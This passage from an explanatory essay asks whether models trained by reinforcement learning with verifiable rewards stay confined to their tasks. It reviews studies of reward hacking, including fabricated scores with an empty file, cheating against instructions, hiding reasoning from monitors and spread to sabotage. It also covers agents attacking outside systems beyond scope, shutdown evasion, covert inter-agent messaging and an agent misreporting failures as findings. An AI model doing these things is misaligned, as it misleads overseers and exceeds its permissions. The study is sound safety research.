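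MONA depends on the approval being a forecast. When the researchers instead had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, the trained model went back to conveying nationality. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make it hard or impossible to learn AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder, because no overseer would have approved of it. They advise against using MONA on current systems.

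They define a step as ending when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. An entire chain of thought written without tools is therefore a single step, so RLVR on ordinary mathematics problems is already as myopic as MONA. Once a model can run code and read the result, an attempt has many steps, and RLVR is then equivalent to the ordinary method in these experiments.

| Design | What earns reward | Over what span | Whether the answer can affect the reward | Cost in ability |
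|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactual oracle** | Accuracy of answers that nobody reads | One question | Not through readers | Handles only questions that an automatic system can later check, and learns only from erased answers |
| **Boxed myopic agent** | The operator's rating | One session in the sealed room | Yes, by persuading the operator, but not through the outside world | Nobody can run it, and its tasks must fit inside the room |
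| **MONA** | Immediate reward plus an overseer's approval | One step | Yes, by misleading the overseer or exploiting a flaw within the step, but not by setting up later steps | Misses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise |
| **RLVR** | Passing an automatic check | One attempt, with or without tools | In mathematics, only by passing or fooling the check. With tools, also by changing what the check looks at | Little on checkable tasks, but gives no direct training on others |

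### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed his argument that high ability need not bring agency, and proposed that very capable AI can consist of services whose goals stay within their tasks. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* describes such a service as a system that produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time.

Drexler holds that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and that strong optimisation can narrow what the system does, because effort spent outside that task is wasted. He also holds that reinforcement learning systems do not seek reward and need not produce agents. Turner later made a similar argument.

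Chess programs may be harmless only because they model nothing except the board. Drexler's argument that a system can have a narrow task and broad knowledge answers this worry. A translation service, for example, may translate better because it has a lot of knowledge about the world, but its only task is still translation.

Drexler treats advice as a separate case, because an adviser that succeeds when the client gets good results has a reason to manipulate the client's decisions. He proposes optimising each suggestion for the results it would have if the client followed it. The adviser can then lay out options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks, and it gains nothing by pushing one of them. The counterfactual oracle is similar in that it isn't rewarded for influencing its readers. Drexler accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages are attractive for bad reasons, and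 that systems driven by reinforcement learning could still be dangerous.

Each RLVR task fits Drexler's picture, since it has a limited result and a token limit. But developers train the same network on millions of episodes in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The boundary between episodes determines how credit is assigned, while the network carries whatever it has learned into the next episode.

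### Goals that reach past the episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this problem precise in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training to gain power later. He separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit people choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivised episode is the span over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this span cannot exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect an update.

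What people call an episode can differ from the span that training optimises over without anyone noticing. As Carlsmith understands it, the design of a transformer means that pretraining also favours computations that help with later tokens. If he is right, pretraining can encourage a model to look ahead even if someone calls the prediction of one token an episode. This would make it less surprising that language models prepare for a rhyme before they write the line.

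Even the incentivised episode limits only what training directly favours. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of getting coins in those ten minutes, or of getting coins over all time. If both goals lead it to collect the same number in training, they earn the same reward, so training does not directly push the model away from the longer-term goal. Carlsmith notes that some people care about effects a trillion years away, although evolution never selected anyone for such effects.

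The reply is that training does correct the longer-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. A model that gives up coins now for more coins next year scores lower, and the update weakens whatever made it do so. The goal can survive if it never conflicts with reward in training, or if the model understands the training and earns high reward to protect the goal, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Isolated mathematics problems offer almost no chance to trade present reward for later gains, so RLVR on them would do little to create such a goal or to remove one that came from pretraining.

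A reader of Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* objected that the incentivised episode is a confused idea and may rule out by definition something that is only rare. Carlsmith warned that readers would confuse it with the intuitive episode and take too much comfort from it. The distinction still has a practical use. Carlsmith points out that people can expose a model that seeks only reward within the episode by giving it an episode in which it knows bad behaviour will be rewarded. A model with longer-term aims might behave well even then.

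### When a model's answers change its later problems

The derivation above treated the problems as given. In practice, a system's behaviour can change the inputs it receives next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that has to predict what users will click. It can learn to predict their clicks better, or it can make users easier to predict by changing their interests or driving some of them away.

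To test which training methods exploit this, they had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Its reward depended on its actions in the current and previous rounds.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent that learns only from the current reward should defect, and agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method, the kind RLVR uses, almost always did.

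Carlsmith was not sure that this had to happen. An agent that starts a round in a good position gets more reward than expected, which might reinforce the policy that put it there. In the table, this effect seems to cancel out. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time at random, so its average reward is −0.25. After a round of cooperation, it beats the average by 0.75 if it defects and by 0.25 if it cooperates. After a round of defection, it falls short by 0.25 if it defects and by 0.75 if it cooperates. A good start reinforces both actions and a bad start weakens both, so the starting position favours neither overall, and defecting still comes out 0.25 above the average and cooperating 0.25 below it.

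Other methods did respond to the hidden incentive. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although Krueger and colleagues had set it to ignore future reward. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its estimate of what cooperating earns comes mostly from rounds that started from a good position.

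Population-based training trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also often led to cooperation when the population was large. In a simulated news service, it made the recommender more accurate sooner and shifted users' interests further. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment mostly removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

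RLVR's own updates should therefore be safe from this, but developers also compare versions of a model and keep the best, and they may choose new problems based on how the model did on earlier ones. Carlsmith thinks these outer loops of selection can be much weaker than the updates, and the numbers support this. Picking the best of 1,000 models gives at most about 10 bits of information about what to favour, whereas R1-Zero's training scored over 5 million attempts. Weak selection could still matter if it acts in the same direction for many generations of models.

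### Longer episodes with tools

The derivation does not fix how long an episode lasts. R1-Zero's episodes ended with an answer to a puzzle or a mathematics problem. A programming agent may work for hours and run hundreds of commands before receiving a single reward. Training then credits every command for its effect on the final check. If extra computers raise the chance of passing and the agent can get them in time, training favours getting them. It also favours returning to the task after each setback, which is the behaviour Soares used to define wanting.

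Carlsmith considers an episode that lasts a month. A model that wants reward within the episode would then have a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward within the month. But that horizon is still limited, and training still penalises a model that gives up reward within the month for something later. He still suspects that long episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. He admits that part of this is only a hazy intuition.

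Developers can respond by keeping episodes short. In the grid world of Farquhar and colleagues, the optimisation span could safely be longer when blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps. But nobody knows in advance how many steps the easiest harmful trick will take, so a developer has to guess low and give up some of the model's ability.

Short episodes also can't directly teach a task such as maximising a company's profit over a year, because each reward would take a year to arrive. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents for such tasks out of components trained on shorter ones, or to reward actions that look likely to lead to good results later. MONA's approval is a reward of the second kind. If it works as intended, the model might learn to pursue next year's profit for its own sake, a goal that extends past the episode and that its developers wanted. Carlsmith adds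 that people who judge actions by forecasts may not notice if the model has learned a slightly different long-term goal, such as profit regardless of the harm to others.

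## Whether the optimisation stays inside the task in practice

A model that had learned only what RLVR directly rewards would cheat on its current task when it could, but would have no goals beyond that task. Studies of real models address three separate questions: whether models exploit the check, whether they break rules to finish their current task, and whether they pursue any goal across tasks. People often cite evidence on one question as if it settled another.

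### An empty file that passed

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks that could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts. One task was to prepare data, train a machine-learning model on it and measure the model's accuracy. The checking program required a report with three accuracy scores, plus a file for the trained model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the checking program and worked out that it never opened the model file. R1-Zero then made up three plausible scores, saved an empty file and passed every automatic check. In its chain of thought, R1-Zero described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

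This is an example of claim 4, about unintended solutions. The task was meant to produce a working model, but the criterion required only a report and a file, and an empty file meets it with much less work. The episode also looks like planning, because R1-Zero seems to have predicted how the checker would treat a submission before making it.

The same thing happens during training. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes chains of thought that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. In one, a model in training considers making a verification function always return "true". In another, a model notes that the tests check only the returned value, and plans to report success immediately whenever the input is empty. Rogero adds that when developers include a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward, models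 can learn to hide such reasoning and keep cheating.

### Cheating against the user's known wishes

A model might cheat because it has misunderstood the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this explanation on OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It found o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks and in at least 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. METR suspects that one reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

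After o3 had planned one of these hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also added instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times.

| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
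| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

A difference of 10 percentage points here is two runs, so the instructions had little or no effect. By contrast, METR knew of only one case of a person cheating on its tasks in this way, although people earned more money for higher scores. o3 received no reward for its scores, because METR was testing the model, not training it. METR therefore thinks o3 learned to cheat during training and kept doing so in tests that looked similar.

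Newer agents behave in much the same way. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven frontier agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid. There is therefore strong evidence that reasoning models exploit imperfect checks, and misunderstanding the user explains only some of this behaviour.

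### Whether stronger models cheat more

If claim 4 is right, stronger optimisation against a flawed check should also make cheating more common. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after pretraining, cheated on 0.6% of tasks, while R1-Zero cheated on 13.9%. Each model received 180 tasks (40 single tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks), so V3 cheated about once and R1-Zero about 25 times. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but their later training differed in more than reinforcement learning.

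Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat in these tests, so a model can be very capable without cheating as R1-Zero did. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the way companies train their products suppresses cheating only while the models can solve the task honestly.

Anthropic has used the same tests on successive models. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from April 2026 on programming problems that have no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of them, or 37.5% when told not to. Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger model, cheated on 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% when it was told not to cheat, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

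Across companies, there is no clear trend in whether more capable models cheat more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes attempted to cheat on security tests, but that more capable models did not do so more often. Other studies that Rogero reviews disagree. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested, whereas stronger models cheated less on the SpecBench benchmark.

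How often models exploit shortcuts depends heavily on the quality of the check. When Thaman closed off shortcuts in the test environment, the share of runs with exploits fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models solved just as many tasks. This supports the part of claim 4 about gaps in the criterion. Evidence is mixed for the prediction that stronger systems will exploit those gaps more often, perhaps because developers train against cheating while making models more capable.

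### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

An experiment Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that reward hacking can spread beyond coding tasks, which would make it more than a fault in developers' tests. The models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and Rogero reports that this drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

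The developers got better results from a small change to the training instructions, which told the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model could still cheat, but it was now following its instructions when it did, so training no longer rewarded it for disobeying them. Rogero says that why this works is poorly understood and that the method has gaps. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

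The reward in Anthropic's experiment came from programming tasks, so sabotaging safety research probably didn't earn any. More likely, the model learned something general from being rewarded for cheating, such as a habit of disregarding what people want. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They measured how far its behaviour shifted towards whatever it believed a grader preferred. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 points in a version trained to reward hack.

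Cheating on purpose-built training tasks is an extreme case, and ordinary RLVR may have a different effect. He and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with others on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that test for subgoals useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or making copies of oneself. But the models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same tasks to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training.

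| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of RLVR | 46.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first and last stages, 13 tasks stopped eliciting power-seeking reasoning and 3 started to. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. More RLVR therefore did not steadily increase such reasoning in these models, though the early rise alone would have looked alarming.

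The test is weak. Another language model judged the answers, and a second judge agreed with it only 69% of the time on average, and 55% of the time at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so some of the decline could come from chains of thought that were cut off before they reached an answer. And what a model writes about avoiding shutdown in an imaginary situation might not match what it would do in a real one.

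### Three readings of the same incidents

In tests, models have bypassed limits on their environment or evaded instructions to shut down. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the computers of an outside company, Hugging Face. People disagree about whether such behaviour comes from persistence at the assigned task, a misreading of unclear instructions or a goal that the model brings to every task.

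Misreading is a reasonable explanation in some cases. A model told to shut down in the middle of a task has two instructions, to finish and to stop, and the prompt may not make clear which has priority. A model that carries on may be acting to avoid shutdown, or may have given more weight to the first instruction. Experimenters can test the misreading explanation by stating the priority plainly. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports that o3 cheated by far the most of five models across chess, programming and shutdown scenarios, often even when told not to.

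AISI also found that, when asked, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. Asking them afterwards can't settle whether they did, since a model that knew it was breaking the rules could give the same answer.

Misunderstanding of the task does not explain the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the agents involved. The instructions permitted only one way of solving each task. The investigation found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope. One agent refused to take part and a few others limited what they did, but ethical doubts rarely changed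 an agent's behaviour much.

The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack mostly concerned the test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
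|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the AI agents that produced them are often unreliable. Even so, the overall pattern favours the first reading, that the agents were pursuing their tasks. The podcaster Robert Wiblin attributes this kind of behaviour to developers training models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem.

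Pursuing a task can be dangerous without any further goal, as Bostrom warned. Unlike a chess program, these agents knew a lot about the systems around them and could act on them, and most showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later. Some also kept trying new approaches for days after earlier ones failed, which is close to what Soares meant by wanting. This is good evidence for the behavioural version of claim 5, about persistent pursuit, at least for capable agents with a lot of time and an impossible task. It is weaker evidence for the stronger version, because nobody gave the agents a different goal partway through to see whether they would drop the old one.

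### Whether anything lasts beyond the task

To get results that would help others, some agents in the incident ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts. This behaviour fits badly with simple pursuit of the task, and training that scores attempts separately would not reinforce it.

The agents that made the sacrifice may have shared a goal with the others, but there are more ordinary explanations. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Several also believed they had already spoiled their own attempt. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." They were still helping the others pass the same test.

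The best evidence for a lasting aim comes from experiments by Højmark and colleagues. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. The models then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

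| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The task was the same in every case, so the differences within each row come from the documents. The models' beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The late version seems to have brought along a concern with graders without any instruction in the prompt to consider them, which makes this a carried goal in the sense used earlier, or at least a carried habit. On 14 sets of programming tests, the average preference for siding with the grader over users or developers also grew during training, though the trend varied from test to test.

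This is moderately good evidence that reinforcement learning can create a tendency to please graders. The evidence comes from versions of one model without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues note that the tendency may depend on the kind of task. Pleasing graders is also a narrower goal than the critics feared, because a model can try to please the grader in each task without working towards anything across tasks. However, the method cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

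Evidence of a model working towards one outcome across separate tasks is much weaker. In the first months of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The web summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview likewise reports "no sign of unexpected coherent goals".

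In ordinary use, models mostly stay within bounds. When OpenAI ran a monitor over about 102,000 responses from o1-preview in 2024, the monitor flagged 0.17% as deceptive and found none that deceived the user for a reason other than satisfying the request. Anthropic reports a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, a much stronger model, similar to the level in Opus 4.8. Rogero says that nearly 2% of the real programming sessions the research group Transluce examined in 2026 contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight. That share is small, but it amounts to many cases when people use a tool millions of times.

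Some of this reassurance comes from the companies that sell the models, and the outside assessments have limits too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and that METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and had little bearing on its conclusions. Monitoring can also miss a lot. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for over two months, at first to pass messages to one another, before a crash in July 2026 led the company to notice.

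## Whether skill at checkable problems carries over to planning in the open world

For nearly all the tasks described so far, a program or an expert could check the result soon after the attempt. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. The critics of tool AI were mostly concerned with plans that have to work in the world, such as a plan to cure a disease.

Suppose a model has to run a chain of vending machines for six months. Nobody can give it complete rules for what customers will buy. If it orders snacks that don't sell, it may find out only weeks later, when they expire, and even then it may not know whether the cause was its choice of snacks or the weather. Suppliers and rivals also react to what it does. A model can abandon a failed approach to a proof and start again, but it can't get back money spent on the wrong stock.

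### Plans too large to write down

Soares argued that difficulties like these rule out an oracle that hands over a finished plan. His example was a chess oracle that has to give all its moves at the start of the game. The right move depends on what the opponent does, so a single list of moves is useless and the oracle would need an answer to every possible reply. With about 30 replies each time, a plan for 40 moves would have to cover about 30^40, or 10^59, lines of play, while a program that waits for each reply has to find only 40 moves.

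Soares thought that scientific research was even harder to plan in advance, because a surprising experiment may call for new concepts. To prepare for every result, the planner would have to work out beforehand what it would learn from each one. An oracle asked for such a plan might find nothing or run out of time. It might return a plan to run another reasoning system as events unfold. Or it might need people to keep sending it observations and to carry out its next action, which they might not understand. Soares thought that calling the system an "oracle" in this last case only gives people false comfort.

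Others in the 2023 discussion replied that people can ask for the best next action whenever something happens. They didn't see why asking many times should differ much from asking once. One suggested that people rate each hour of a system's actions by how well those actions seemed to serve a six-month objective, which is much like the approval in MONA. A system trained this way might aim for good ratings rather than the objective.

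Soares is right that the planning can't all happen before the work starts. A useful planner has to keep reasoning for as long as the project lasts, but the reply is right that this doesn't give it a goal of its own, since the user can state the goal in every request. The answers to those requests must also fit together. A model that runs a business one answer at a time could keep switching plans, as the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues did in winning positions, unless it keeps notes or has some other way to stick to one plan.

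### What practice at mathematics does for other skills

If RLVR on mathematics teaches planning in general, it should also improve a model's work in other fields. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, one by RLVR and another by imitating a larger model's correct solutions.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
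|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Science questions | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Planning questions | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised programming scores by 11 percentage points, while imitation lowered them. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods among more than 20 public reasoning models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model less. On mathematics problems, it mainly shifted the probabilities of words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also shifted those of many words irrelevant to the task. This fits the view that RLVR strengthens habits of reasoning that a model can use in other subjects.

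The rise in the planning score is the hardest result to interpret, though it looks like the most relevant. A third copy was trained to imitate solutions written without extended reasoning. It barely improved at mathematics, averaging 32.3%, yet it scored 69.3% on the planning questions. The planning score can therefore jump with no reinforcement learning and hardly any gain in mathematics. Much of the increase may come from learning to answer in the form the test requires.

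This one test also has a large effect on the study's summary measure of transfer, which is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on the tests of other kinds of reasoning, but that figure would be only about 15 without the planning test, where its score rose sixfold. This shows a modest transfer of skill from one set of questions with known answers to another.

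### Rewards when no program can check the answer

Much open-ended work has no verifier. Developers can have another language model judge the answers, despite the risk of reward hacking. They can also reward a model for answers it gives confidently or repeatedly, though this tends to reinforce its existing biases.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, used a different reward, which needs only a question and a reference answer. The model writes some reasoning z, and the reward depends on how probable the reference answer then becomes. One version of the reward is

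R(z) = (c_1 · c_2 · … · c_T)^(1/T)

where c_i is the probability that the model gives to token i of the reference answer after writing z. Suppose an answer has three easy tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and a hard one with a probability of 0.1. If the reasoning raises the hard token to 0.5, R rises from 0.52 to 0.78. A plain average would rise only from 0.7 to 0.8, because the easy tokens dominate it. Wang and colleagues found that training on the plain average could lead models to stop writing useful reasoning.

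Researchers trained models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 question-answer pairs using reinforcement learning without a verifier. Their method beat both ordinary fine-tuning and earlier verifier-free methods, so reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without an automatic check. However, somebody has to supply the reference answer. If the question asks for a business plan, the method rewards reasoning that makes somebody's existing plan more predictable, whether or not that plan would work.

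Forecasting comes closer to checking answers against the real world. A developer can take questions that were resolved after the model's pretraining data ended, ask the model for a probability p, and give a reward of −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This avoids the wait for an outcome, but the feedback is still noisy, unlike that of a proof checker, which can settle whether a proof is correct in one attempt. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% beats one who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question is either +0.07 or −0.13. It takes about 340 independent questions before the better forecaster's lead is twice its standard error.

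Forecasting also trains only part of what a planner needs. In Karnofsky's program, it would improve f, which predicts outcomes. A planner has to compare the outcomes of several actions, but a resolved question shows only what followed the action somebody took. A model could learn to forecast very well which companies will fail without learning what would prevent the failures.

### Simulated businesses

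Simulations can show the consequences of a model's own decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The models had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Each model had five runs, most of which used about 25 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, finished with an average net worth of $2,218. The reasoning model o3-mini averaged $907, and the one person who tried the task finished with $844. The two models differ in many ways, but o3-mini's skill at checkable problems wasn't enough to put it ahead.

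Every model failed in some runs. In its worst run, Sonnet believed that an order had arrived before it had, and could not restock the machine. It sent emails announcing that the business was closing, then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. The failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up. They fit Soares's claim that failing at long tasks and failing to return to a target go together. But in its best run, Sonnet kept to one strategy throughout and noticed that sales rose at weekends.

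*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a much harder version that puts one agent in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. Its customers are based partly on sales records from a real vending company. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and stock expires 30 or 90 days after it arrives. Each machine visit costs 35 yuan.

Leaving out weather and holidays, a product's appeal to customers is

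w = b · √F · min(1, q/5) · (p/p₀)^(−ε)

Here b is the product's basic popularity at that machine, F is how full the machine is, q is the number of units on the shelf, p is the price and p₀ is the usual price. The exponent ε is between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the location. With ε = 3, a price 10% above the usual one lowers a product's appeal by 25%. Having four units on the shelf instead of five lowers it by 20%, and a half-empty machine lowers the appeal of everything in it by 29%. The agent has only a general description of these effects. When sales fall, it has to work out which of them is responsible, and it never learns how many customers wanted something that had run out.

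Shi and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. The models often improved one measure, such as keeping products available, but storage and visits then cancelled out the benefit. They also had trouble turning feedback into better policies. Stronger models might beat the rules, but the comparison shows that a program can do well at this task without planning each decision afresh if people have already worked out good rules.

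Newer models seem to stay coherent for longer. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed less than 20%. Progress in games has been faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

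It is hard to say how much of this comes from RLVR on mathematics and code. Part of it comes from tools. For example, saving notes to files improved Claude Fable 5's play at Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Games and simulated businesses also compute their own scores, so developers can use them as verifiers and train on them directly. If they do, a high score in a simulated business may show skill at that kind of business without any transfer from mathematics.

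### Freelance projects

Paid work is a better test of whether models are useful outside such simulations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

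The best score in October 2025 was 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives results from November.

| Published | Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
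| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is very fast progress on work that people paid for. But the projects demand much less open-world planning than their length suggests. The brief and files contain what the agent needs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent can also redo a bad drawing before anyone sees it. The index therefore leaves out most of the difficulties that separate running a business from proving a theorem.

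The failures also look more like poor workmanship than poor planning. In the 2025 tests, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. The Center for AI Safety found that agents do not succeed less often on projects that take a person longer. If long plans were the main obstacle, longer projects should usually be harder. Human hours are a rough measure of planning, though, since a skilled artist may spend a whole day on a drawing that requires few decisions about what to do next.

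Several changes besides RLVR could explain the higher scores. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each submission, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This loop is an explicit search that people designed, like the cycle of judging and revision in Nemotron's olympiad entry. The Center says it improved the results.

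Better vision may also have helped. Anthropic reports that from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, scores rose from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts and from 27.6% to 64.9% on simulated robotics. Scores on a test of difficult academic questions rose less, from 65.6% to 74.2%. A model that sees its own drawings more accurately can correct more of its mistakes. Anthropic's figures don't separate the effect of better vision from the effects of better planning or direct training on similar projects.

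Developers who want to train on such projects would need a cheaper judge than a panel of people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators on earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator and submitted it as a picture of its 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to detect this. Training against a judge that doesn't open it would reward fakes like this, as claim 4, about unintended solutions, predicts.

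Models show a different weakness in open-ended research. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

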